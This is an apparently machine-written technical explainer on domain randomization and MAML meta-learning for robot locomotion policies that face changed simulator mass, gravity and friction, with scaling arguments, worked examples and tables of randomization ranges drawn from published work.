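# Domain randomization and MAML-style meta-learning for reinforcement-learning policies under changed simulator dynamics

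## What happens to a trained policy when gravity or body mass changes?

Domain randomization and model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) both prepare a simulated robot's controller for physics it did not train in. The controller, or policy, is here a neural network that takes in measurements such as joint angles and outputs actions such as motor torques. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that uses trial and error to adjust the network's weights and raise the return, the sum of numerical rewards over one episode. Domain randomization trains a single policy across many versions of the physics. MAML trains starting weights that can be adapted to a new version in a few further training steps.

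The need for such methods comes from robotics, where trial and error is much cheaper and safer in a simulator than on a real machine, but every simulator is wrong somewhere. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes the mismatch to missing physical effects, badly estimated parameters and the approximations of numerical integration. It gives the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate, so the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the real robot moving. Researchers can study the same problem without hardware by training a policy in a simulator, changing one of the simulator's physical parameters, and running the policy again.

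The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the dynamics as fixed and searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

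A change of gravity or mass needs one more symbol. Let ξ stand for the simulator's physical parameters and write the dynamics as p_ξ. Each value of ξ then picks out one MDP from a family whose members share their states, actions and reward, and a policy π has an expected return for each of them:

J(π, ξ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ], with states following p_ξ.

Muratore and colleagues use nearly this notation, with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the family a contextual MDP and require the parameter to stay constant within an episode. Their "context" is the physical parameter itself, not an agent's estimate of it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same structure,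 varying gravity or friction, and hides the parameter from the agent. This matters because a policy that receives only the current joint angles and velocities cannot distinguish a heavy body from a light one in the same posture, so it sends both the same torques.

Training at one value of ξ, the source dynamics, optimizes J only at that value. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes the usual result as overfitting to those parameters. How much return the policy loses under the changed physics, the target dynamics, depends on the simulated body and the change.

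### The bodies used in tests

Most of the relevant experiments use a few simple figures in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move under torque, gravity and contact. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library, says in its announcement *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that the figures date from around 2012 and are not realistic as robots. They still became standard tests after entering OpenAI's Gym library in 2016, and have been used in hundreds of papers or more. Tests that change only the physics are rare. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one of those varied nothing else. Building a simulator with adjustable physics is harder than changing a scene's appearance or layout.

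The foundation's documentation pages *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant* give the current (v5) specifications.

| Body | Form | Motor torques | Numbers observed | Seconds per action | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 0.05 | nothing |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | 0.008 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilt of 0.2 radians |
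| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 0.008 | torso outside 0.8 to 2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 radian |
| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 105 | 0.05 | torso outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 actions, and every action component lies between −1 and 1. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared action components. With six components, that penalty cannot exceed 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode, so a return in the thousands mainly reflects speed. A return of 4,500 over 1,000 steps means an average speed between 4.5 and 5.1 metres per second. The 17 observed numbers are positions, angles and velocities, and do not include mass or gravity.

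The other three bodies also earn 1 point for every step they stay up, and by default a fall ends the episode, so they lose any reward from the remaining steps. Hopper's tilt limit is only about 11 degrees. A modest change in mass can therefore make Hopper lose most of its return in one stumble, while the standard HalfCheetah just runs badly until the episode ends. Some experiments change the rule for ending episodes. For example, *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (Song, Mavalankar and colleagues, 2020) ended HalfCheetah episodes when the body fell, so its returns are not directly comparable with those from the standard version.

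Dynamics and observations can also differ between versions of the same environment. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 sets both to 1.9. Version 5 of Ant includes the external forces on its body parts in the observations, while version 4 omits them by default. Those forces depend on how hard the ground pushes on the body, so a policy in version 5 may get some evidence of Ant's weight at every step, which a HalfCheetah policy never does.

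### What extra mass or gravity does to a gait

Some of the effect can be worked out on paper. Let q be the configuration of the body, meaning its joint angles and the position of its torso. The equation of motion is

M(q) q″ + C(q, q′) q′ + g G(q) = τ + F.

Here M contains the masses and rotational inertias, the C term covers the centrifugal and similar forces of moving limbs, g G(q) is the pull of gravity, τ is the motor torque, and F is the effect of ground contact. If every part keeps its shape and its inertia scales with its mass, then M, C and G are all proportional to mass.

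Now multiply all masses by k. The whole left side grows by k, and dividing through gives

M q″ + C q′ + g G = τ/k + F/k.

Multiplying the mass of every body part by k has the same effect on motion as dividing the motor torque by k. This holds during contact with a rigid floor because the floor pushes just hard enough to keep the foot from sinking in, and the friction limit is proportional to that push, so contact forces k times as large obey the same rules as before. A body at 150% of normal mass therefore responds to each action as the normal body would with motors at two thirds of their strength. The policy can keep its old gait by multiplying its torques by 1.5, but because actions are capped at 1, this works only if the old gait never used more than two thirds of the available torque.

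If a gait q(t) works under normal gravity with torque τ(t), the same gait played √k times faster can work under gravity k times stronger, provided the torques and contact forces are also k times larger. Playing it faster multiplies velocities by √k and accelerations by k. The C term is quadratic in velocity, so it grows by k, as does the gravity term. Every term on the left side of the equation of motion is therefore k times larger. At double gravity, the body can make the same strides about 1.41 times faster with twice the torque. An unadapted policy will not produce this gait, because it would have to double its torques while receiving velocities 41% higher than the ones it trained on.

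Doubling body mass and doubling gravity both halve the strength of the motors relative to the weight they carry, but they affect speed differently. In an idealized model, the normal body under double gravity can perform every motion that the double-mass body can under normal gravity, but 1.41 times faster, so its top running speed is also 1.41 times as high. A mass of 200% and a gravity of 200% are therefore not equally hard tests, even though papers tend to plot them on matching axes.

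When k is below 1, the body needs less torque to move. At half mass, it can reproduce any motion of the normal body with half the torque. HalfCheetah also penalizes smaller actions less, so the best achievable return cannot fall. A fixed policy can still fail because its torques are now twice as strong as the motion needs.

A trained policy can overcorrect when the body becomes lighter. Suppose it brakes a single joint with a torque of −K times the joint's velocity v, and holds that torque for one control step of length Δt. With inertia m, the next velocity is (1 − KΔt/m)v. If KΔt/m is 1.2, each step multiplies the velocity by −0.2 and the joint soon comes to rest. If the inertia is halved, the factor becomes −1.4, so each correction overshoots by more than the original error and the joint swings faster until the torque reaches the action limits. A trained network is more complicated than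 this brake, but it has also learned how strongly to respond to each error. The unadapted HalfCheetah policy of Song and colleagues averaged about 920 at half mass, compared with about 4,170 at 120%. If the scaling argument holds, most of the loss at half mass comes from the policy rather than the body.

The effect of low gravity is less clear. At half gravity, the slowed-down gait runs at about 0.71 of the old speed and needs half the torque, which leaves torque to spare for other gaits. This argument does not show whether any of those gaits is faster than the normal-gravity optimum. The old policy suffers because it pushes off as hard as it did under full weight, so the body spends longer in the air, where it has nothing to push against.

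This analysis ignores parts of the real simulator. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists joint settings for stiffness (a spring at the joint), damping, friction and armature (extra rotational inertia), as well as settings for how contacts yield. One cheetah model hosted on Hugging Face, a different build from Gymnasium's, has a total mass of 14 and a default joint stiffness of 8, damping of 0.01 and armature of 0.1. A spring's torque doesn't depend on the body's mass, so to keep the old gait at k times the mass, the motors must supply k times their old torque plus k − 1 times the spring torque. The spring torque may help or hinder the motors, depending on the phase of the stride. Armature doesn't grow with the body's mass either, so M is not quite proportional to that mass.

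Soft contacts have a settling time that does not shorten when the gait speeds up. The policy's reaction time does not shorten either. HalfCheetah acts every 0.05 seconds, so a gait 1.41 times faster gets fewer corrections per stride. Muratore and colleagues also warn that low masses quickly make the simulator's equations stiff, meaning that they need very small time steps or a different solver. This could partly explain a terrible score at very low mass. The scaling argument gives the direction and rough size of an effect, but I would not be surprised by exceptions for bodies with strong springs.

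### Inside and outside the training range

When a policy has been trained on several values of ξ, experimenters have to specify whether they are testing it inside the training range (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). Extrapolation exposes the policy to an out-of-distribution shift, such as 150% of normal mass after training on 70% to 130%.

When two parameters vary, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy trained with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that each occurred in training, but never together. They call this combinatorial interpolation and expect it to be harder than ordinary interpolation.

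Changing mass and gravity together can force a policy to extrapolate in motor load even when each parameter stays within its training range. If training covers masses up to 130% at normal gravity, and gravities up to 130% at normal mass, a target with both at 120% lies inside each interval. But by the scaling argument, the same strides now need 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the normal torque, and no training condition required more than 1.3 times.

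*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was one of the early systematic tests of how well policies generalize to changed dynamics. It used three versions of six environments, including HalfCheetah and Hopper. The default version fixes every parameter. The random version draws new parameters each episode from intervals around the defaults, such as a torso density of 750 to 1,250 around a default of 1,000. The extreme version draws motor power, torso density and joint friction all from the bands just outside those intervals, which for density are 500 to 750 and 1,250 to 1,500. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the study measured whether the policy walked 20 metres instead of its raw return, because a heavier torso uses more energy in the simulator and energy use affects the reward.

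On Hopper, policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) succeeded in about 86% of episodes when trained and tested at the default settings, and in about 40% when trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score was about 10%. This score is the geometric mean of three success rates: default training with random testing, default training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing. Because it combines results from policies trained with and without variation, it cannot show which of them failed. The experimenters picked the ranges by hand so that a default-trained policy would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. That choice partly explains the steep decline, and other bodies or milder ranges would give a smaller one.

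Tests also differ in how much adaptation data, meaning experience from the target dynamics, the policy gets before it is scored. It gets none in a zero-shot test, while in a few-shot test it gets a small amount and its weights may change before the scored episodes begin. Kirk and colleagues count a policy with memory as zero-shot even if it adapts its behaviour during the test episode, since no training takes place between episodes. Domain randomization is normally a zero-shot method and MAML a few-shot one, so if their scores are compared directly, MAML has had target data that the other policy lacked.

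### Two reference scores

A return of 2,400 on a heavier HalfCheetah is hard to interpret by itself, because extra mass can lower the best return that any policy could reach. The generalization gap, which many papers report as the difference between training and test returns, does not solve this problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and that a test set may be harder or easier than the training set. Even a perfectly adapted policy would have a gap on a body with weak motors.

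Two reference scores help. One is the return of the unadapted source policy in the target dynamics, which shows how much damage the change did. The other is the return of a policy trained from scratch in the target dynamics, which estimates how much was there to recover. The share recovered is then

(J_method − J_source) / (J_target − J_source),

with all three returns measured in the target. If the source policy scored 2,000 and direct training reaches 2,500, the policy with 2,400 has recovered 80% of the loss. If direct training reaches 4,500, it has recovered 16%. The fraction becomes erratic when the two references lie close together, as they may after a mild change, and there the raw returns are the better guide.

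Song and colleagues varied gravity and mass between 50% and 200% of normal. In their main experiments they plotted both references, using PPO for the policy trained directly in the target. On HalfCheetah, PPO finished above all the adaptation methods, as expected of a ceiling, but needed far more data. On Ant, their own adapted policy scored higher than PPO even after both had converged. A policy trained in the target is limited by its algorithm and training budget, so a recovered share above 100% is possible and is not necessarily a mistake.

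## How does domain randomization train one policy for many dynamics?

Domain randomization keeps the ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and changes the dynamics in which the policy gathers experience. Instead of maximizing the return J(π, ξ) at one value of the physical parameters ξ, it maximizes the average over a distribution p(ξ):

J_DR(π) = E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p.

The distribution is usually uniform over the training range. Training then repeats the following steps:

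1. Draw a value of ξ from p, for example a torso mass of 112% and a friction of 0.8.
2. Set the simulator to those values and put the body back in its starting pose.
3. Run the current policy for one episode and record its observations, actions and rewards. The parameters stay constant throughout, and the policy does not receive them.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there is a batch of episodes from many different dynamics.
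5. Update the network's weights on the whole batch with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, then return to step 1.

Because p does not depend on the policy's weights, the gradient of the average return is the average of the gradients at each ξ. If, in some posture, a stronger push works better for heavy bodies and a weaker one for light bodies, the update averages the two gradients and the policy learns a push of intermediate strength.

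Drawing simulator parameters once per episode is the most common choice, although Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step would make the returns much noisier and typically require rebuilding the simulation each time.

### From random textures to random masses

The method took its present form in two papers from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They randomized the lights, camera position, clutter and textures, and deliberately made the textures unrealistic. They hypothesized that a network trained on enough variety would treat real images as one more variation. The trained network located real objects with an average error of about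 1.5 cm.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized a simulator's physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint and the friction of the puck. A memoryless policy trained at fixed parameters failed in all 10 trials on the real arm, while one trained with randomization succeeded in about 67% of 12 trials. A policy with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. The samples are small, but the difference between 0% and 67% is unlikely to be due to chance.

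The distribution of the parameters matters as well as their range. Peng and colleagues let link masses vary from 25% to 400% of normal. A uniform draw from that interval would make only a fifth of the links lighter than normal. They drew the logarithm of the mass uniformly instead, which makes half of the links lighter.

They also tested which parameters mattered by fixing some of them while training the policy with memory. On the real arm, randomizing the time between actions mattered more than randomizing the link masses. Fixing the link masses reduced success from 89% to 64%, while fixing the time between actions reduced it to 29%.

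Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. Their controller was arguably the first to be learned in simulation and transferred to a real robot.

### Why a memoryless policy has to compromise

An example shows how much reward a memoryless policy loses by treating light and heavy bodies alike. Suppose a joint should accelerate at a rate of 1, and an action a produces an acceleration of a/m, where m is the mass relative to normal. The reward is −(a/m − 1)², which is zero when the acceleration is 1. Half of the training episodes have m = 0.5 and the other half have m = 1.5.

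| Action a | Reward at m = 0.5 | Reward at m = 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.11 | −0.56 |
| 1.5 | −4.00 | 0 | −2.00 |

A policy given the mass would choose a torque of 0.5 for the light body or 1.5 for the heavy one and lose nothing. The best single torque is 0.6, which is too high for the light body and too low for the heavy one. A body of normal mass needs 1.0, so its joint would accelerate 40% too slowly. The policy becomes cautious because too much torque does more harm on the light body than too little does on the heavy one, not because the objective explicitly rewards caution. If the task penalized weak pushes more severely, the best single torque would be higher.

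Feedback reduces the problem over an episode. If a push was too weak, the velocity in the next observation is too low, and the policy can push again without identifying the cause. One memoryless policy can therefore produce walking with many different masses.

Feedback helps much less when the mass changes what the policy should do. In *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored about 75 after training on randomized masses, compared with 555 for a method that estimated the mass from recent experience. But when the task was to throw balls of varying mass into a goal, SAC scored 946 and the estimating method 789. The two methods differ in more than the mass estimate, so the scores don't isolate the effect of ignoring mass,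 but they do show that this effect depends heavily on the task.

### How wide should the range be?

Suppose the two masses in the example are 1 − d and 1 + d. The best single action is then (1 − d²)/(1 + d²), and the average loss is d²/(1 + d²). This loss is about 0.04 at ±20% and 0.20 at ±50%. A wider range therefore raises the lowest average loss that a memoryless policy can reach, even with unlimited training. A narrower range reduces this loss but is more likely to exclude the target dynamics.

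Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured this trade-off on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They took one apart and weighed its pieces, so they let mass vary only from 80% to 120%. They estimated rotational inertia by assuming uniform density, so they gave it a wider range of 50% to 150%. Friction ran from 0.5 to 1.25, the typical range for rubber feet on carpet. In simulated tests across these ranges, controllers trained with random parameters and random pushes had a lower average return than those trained without them, but their returns varied less. When only inertia changed, the unrandomized controller had a higher peak return but could lose much of it at other inertia values.

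Randomization helped on the real Minitaur, but Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* with a larger four-legged robot, the Laikago. Their policies walked on the real robot without randomization. In simulation, the pacing policies, which moved both legs on one side together, could stay up with about 20 kg added to the body. Adding randomization to the trotting policy lowered its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

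Randomizing mass did not even guarantee more tolerance to mass. Xie and colleagues also trained pacing policies without body-velocity measurements. In simulation, the policies trained without randomization could carry about 18 kg of extra weight. Those trained with mass randomized by ±20%, along with inertia, motor gain and delay, could carry only about 9 kg. Randomization raised the delay the policies could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot's delay was below 4 milliseconds. Each figure averages only three trained policies, so the figures are imprecise. Still, randomization seems to have reduced tolerance to weight in exchange for tolerance to delays the robot did not have.

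The two robots' different delays may explain much of the disagreement. Minitaur's walking controller had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds, several times that of the Laikago. Xie and colleagues name Minitaur as a robot that needs randomized delay, and recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause failures in simulated tests.

Very wide randomization ranges can stop a policy from learning. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a box while varying 17 parameters, including the box's mass and centre of mass. Policies trained on the full range from the beginning succeeded in 0.02% of simulated tests over that range, compared with 15% for policies trained without any randomization.

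A wide range may also include dynamics that make the task physically impossible. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that must hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight, it can hold on slopes up to 30 degrees. With slopes drawn uniformly from −90 to 90 degrees, the cart could not hold its position in two thirds of the episodes, yet those episodes would still contribute to every update. A walking robot would similarly fail if its weight exceeded what its motors can support.

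Most methods draw each parameter independently. Tan and colleagues let both mass and motor strength vary from 80% to 120%. By the scaling argument of the previous section, the gait depends roughly on the ratio of mass to motor strength, which ranges more widely than either parameter, from 0.67 to 1.5. The policy gets little practice at the extremes, though, because only about 1.4% of episodes have a ratio above 1.4.

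### Training on the worst episodes

An average can hide failures. As *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) points out, it can be close to its maximum even if the return drops sharply in some part of the range. EPOpt (ensemble policy optimization), which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, introduced before the two papers above, replaces the average over all dynamics with the average over the worst fraction ε:

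maximize (1/ε) ∫ J(π, ξ) p(ξ) dξ over those ξ with J(π, ξ) ≤ y,

where y is the return for which P( J(π, ξ) ≤ y ) = ε.

This quantity is the conditional value at risk. Setting ε = 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and as ε approaches 0, the objective approaches the return under the worst dynamics.

The algorithm simulates a batch of episodes with different parameters, ranks them by return, and updates the policy on the lowest-scoring fraction ε. With ε = 0.1 and 200 episodes, 20 contribute to the update. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that small values of ε made learning unstable early on, when the policy still needs good episodes to learn from, so they used all episodes (ε = 1) for the first few iterations. On Hopper, the resulting policy kept a high return across torso masses at which the robot fell over under policies trained on a single mass.

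In the two-mass example, the worst half of the episodes are those with whichever mass gives the lower reward. The best action under EPOpt with ε = 0.5 is therefore 0.75, where the two rewards are equal. The worst reward improves from −0.36 to −0.25, while the average drops from −0.20 to −0.25. A user who cares most about avoiding falls may accept the lower average.

EPOpt is more sensitive to the choice of range. If a tenth of the range is impossible to control, episodes from that tenth will tend to fill the worst tenth of the batch, and the policy will train mostly on bodies it cannot control. Because EPOpt selects individual episodes, it can also select an easy body because of an unlucky start rather than difficult dynamics.

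### Choosing which dynamics to sample

Active domain randomization keeps the range fixed but samples some parts of it more often. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) used a simple spacecraft-landing game to show why this can help. Main engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13, and weak engines made landing harder. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 produced better results across the full range than uniform sampling did.

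Such a region is usually hard to identify in advance, so their method learns which parameters to sample. It runs the current policy in both the default dynamics and a randomized version, and a discriminator network learns to tell the two sets of episodes apart. A sampler receives a reward for proposing parameters whose episodes the discriminator identifies as randomized. As the policy improves under those parameters, the difference shrinks and the sampler shifts to others. In the landing game, it first concentrated on strong engines and later on weak ones. The reward measures how differently the policy behaves, which only approximates difficulty, since a light body might run in an unusual way and still run well.

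Automatic domain randomization (ADR, an abbreviation it shares with active domain randomization) changes the range from which each simulator parameter is drawn. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) began with zero-width ranges around parameters calibrated on the real hand. Gravity was among the parameters that could vary. At intervals, the algorithm sets one parameter to an edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves the edge outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the algorithm moves the edge back.

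Tiboni and colleagues criticize the cost of this procedure, since each evaluation informs at most one edge of one range. Their own method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the parameters together by solving

maximize H(p) subject to P(success) ≥ α,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. It estimates the success rate under a slightly wider distribution by reweighting episodes from training, so it needs no separate tests. In most of their experiments α was 0.5. On the box-pushing task, DORAEMON reached 67% success in simulation and 60% on the real arm, compared with 30% and 27% for the automatic method of Akkaya and colleagues. These policies all received a short history of states and actions, so the scores are not those of memoryless policies.

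On six MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, DORAEMON also beat training on the full range from the start, even when its own distribution eventually grew to cover that range. The order of training therefore matters as well as the distribution's final width, probably because the policy learns to move before training includes difficult bodies. The user still has to define success. On Hopper, lowering the required return widened the distribution but reduced the policy's typical return.

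Another option is to fit the distribution to data from the target. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this with Bayes' rule. After running the policy in the target dynamics, they gave each candidate ξ a new probability proportional to

p(ξ) × p_ξ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p_ξ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …,

so parameters that predict the observed motion gain weight. They then trained the policy again on the updated distribution. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, also alternated between real and simulated experience. Muratore and colleagues describe their approach as adjusting a distribution over simulators to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real trajectories.

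According to Muratore and colleagues, fitted ranges usually give better final performance than fixed ones. However, fitting them requires target data, so a fair comparison would be with few-shot methods such as MAML.

### Ranges in current use for legged robots

Domain randomization remains common in robotics. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls it widely adopted, and *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (Han and Sengupta, 2026) lists it among the usual ways to move four-legged walking policies from simulation to hardware. Byrd and colleagues repeat the older criticism that policies trained with a wide randomization range tend to be too conservative.

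Several projects publish their settings. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) and *ELEVATE* (2026) are about four-legged robots, and the one in *ELEVATE* has an arm on its back. *RPL* (2026), *SSR* (2026), *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) are about humanoids. Where a project lists two kinds of ground friction, the table gives static friction, which resists the start of sliding.

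| Project | Mass of individual parts | Mass added to one part | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Isaac Sim-to-Real* | 80% to 130% | not listed | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| *ELEVATE* | 80% to 120% (arm only) | −1 to +3 kg (body) | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| *RPL* | 90% to 120% | −1 to +3 kg (body) | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| *SSR* | 90% to 110% | −2 to +12.5 kg (body) | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | not listed | −1 to +2 kg (torso) | 0.3 to 1.6 |
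| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | not listed | 0 to +1 kg (hands) | 0.3 to 1.6 |

The ranges for individual parts are much narrower than the 50% to 200% that Song and colleagues tested in simulation. They look like allowances for measurement error. The added masses look like allowances for a payload, which would explain why most of their ranges extend further upwards than downwards. Friction varies far more, by a factor of six in SSR, presumably because developers can weigh a robot's legs but cannot know every floor it will walk on. Many of the projects also randomize motor properties, delays and sudden pushes. For example, SSR varies motor strength from 80% to 120%.

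These settings show which ranges developers use, not how much each range contributes to success. Some may be inherited from a common template, since the two humanoid projects at the bottom of the table have the same intervals as each other for both static and sliding friction. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) observed that researchers tuned such distributions by hand and that the best way to pick them was unclear. The 2026 tables still consist mostly of fixed intervals.

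Large parallel simulations have changed the training loop slightly. Isaac Sim-to-Real ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trained a sprinting humanoid, changes some parameters at every reset, but others, including a mass offset of up to 5 kg either way, keep the value drawn at startup. Variety in those fixed parameters comes from training many robots in parallel, each with different values.

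ELEVATE, RPL, SSR, HoloMotion-1 and the behaviour foundation model do not randomize gravity, probably because their robots will all work on Earth. They therefore offer no typical range for it. Randomizing mass only partly prepares a policy for a change in gravity, because mass and gravity affect a moving body differently.

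## How does MAML prepare a policy to be changed by a few gradient steps?

A MAML policy changes its weights in the target dynamics, unlike a policy trained with domain randomization. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. It is called "model-agnostic" because it applies to any model that learns by gradient descent, including image classifiers. According to *METTA* (2026), most work on meta-learning for reinforcement learning still builds on this kind of method.

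Write J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of the policy with weights θ under physical parameters ξ. One adaptation step changes the weights to

θ′ = θ + α ∇J(θ, ξ),

where the gradient ∇J is the direction in which the return rises fastest and α is a step size. This is the inner update. Meta-training looks for the initial weights that give the highest return after the update, averaged over the training range:

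J_MAML(θ) = E[ J(θ′, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p.

If α is zero, the update leaves the policy unchanged and this becomes the objective of domain randomization. Otherwise the objective includes only the return after the update, so the initial policy can perform poorly as long as a gradient step from it produces a good policy.

### One iteration of meta-training

Finn and colleagues call each MDP a task and allow tasks to differ in any respect. When only the physics varies, a task is one value of ξ, and an iteration goes as follows:

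1. Draw a batch of values ξ₁, ξ₂, … from the training range.
2. For each ξᵢ, run the policy with the current initial weights θ for K episodes.
3. Estimate ∇J(θ, ξᵢ) from those episodes and take the inner step, which gives separate weights θ′ᵢ for each ξᵢ.
4. Run each adjusted policy for a new set of episodes in the same dynamics.
5. From the new episodes, estimate how θ should have been different for the adjusted policies to do better, and update θ in that direction.
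6. Discard the adjusted weights and return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, and step 5 is the outer-loop update. Step 4 needs new episodes because the old ones came from a policy that acted differently. *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (2019) applies this scheme to randomized dynamics. It takes several consecutive inner steps, each with its own K episodes, and passes the outer gradient back through all the steps.

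### What one adaptation costs

Only the inner loop runs in the target dynamics. The initial policy collects K episodes, the algorithm computes one gradient step from them, and the adjusted policy replaces the initial one. A further step needs K more episodes, collected with the adjusted policy. The algorithm never receives the value of ξ, but it needs to measure rewards in the target dynamics.

In the locomotion experiments of Finn and colleagues, an episode lasted 200 actions. Each step used 20 episodes, except for an Ant that had to run forwards or backwards, which used 40. Counting one simulator step per action, the adaptation data amount to:

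| Task | Gradient steps | Episodes | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most locomotion tasks | 1 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Most locomotion tasks | 3 | 60 | 12,000 |
| Ant, forwards or backwards | 1 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Ant, forwards or backwards | 3 | 120 | 24,000 |

Each action in Gymnasium's HalfCheetah lasts 0.05 seconds, so 4,000 steps are 200 seconds of running. If each of the 20 episodes ran for the full 1,000 actions, they would take about 17 minutes. The unadapted policy controls the body throughout the first 20 episodes, so a real robot might fall in many of them. The episodes that measure the final score add to this time.

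Meta-training needs far more data, although all of it can come from a simulator. Finn and colleagues used 40 tasks per iteration and up to 500 iterations. If the second set of episodes is as large as the first, each iteration uses 1,600 episodes, or 320,000 simulator steps, and the whole run uses up to 160 million steps.

They meta-trained for a single inner step of size 0.1. In the tests they allowed more steps and halved the step size after the first, because this worked better. A user can continue for hundreds of steps. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *ProMP* that if fast adaptation fails, the agent falls back on ordinary policy-gradient learning. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the guarantees for such learning are weak and that a single step can make the policy worse.

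### The second-derivative term

To improve θ, the outer loop needs the derivative of J(θ′, ξ) with respect to θ, and θ′ depends on θ in two ways. Suppose that one initial weight θⱼ increases by a small amount δ. The adjusted weight θ′ⱼ starts from a higher value, so it increases by δ too. But the inner gradient is now computed at a different point, so every adjusted weight θ′ₖ also shifts by αδ ∂²J/∂θⱼ∂θₖ. Putting both effects together with the chain rule gives

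∇J_MAML(θ) = E[ (I + αH) ∇J(θ′, ξ) ],

where I is the identity matrix and H, the Hessian, holds all the second derivatives of J(θ, ξ) with respect to the initial weights. The gradient on the right is taken at the adjusted weights. With several inner steps there is one such factor for each step.

Finn and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. If it takes HalfCheetah's 17 observations and outputs 6 torques, this network has 12,506 parameters, and its Hessian has about 156 million entries. Software can avoid computing them all by directly computing the product of the Hessian and a vector, but this takes an extra backward pass through the network.

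First-order MAML, which *Directed-MAML* (2025) describes as needing less computation than full MAML, replaces I + αH with I. It still takes the gradient at the adjusted weights, but ignores how the initial weights affect the inner gradient. In an image-classification test with five examples per class, Finn and colleagues got 63.15% accuracy without the second derivatives and 63.11% with them, and leaving them out made the network computation about 33% faster. They suggest that second derivatives are mostly close to zero in the type of network they used. They did not report the same comparison for reinforcement learning.

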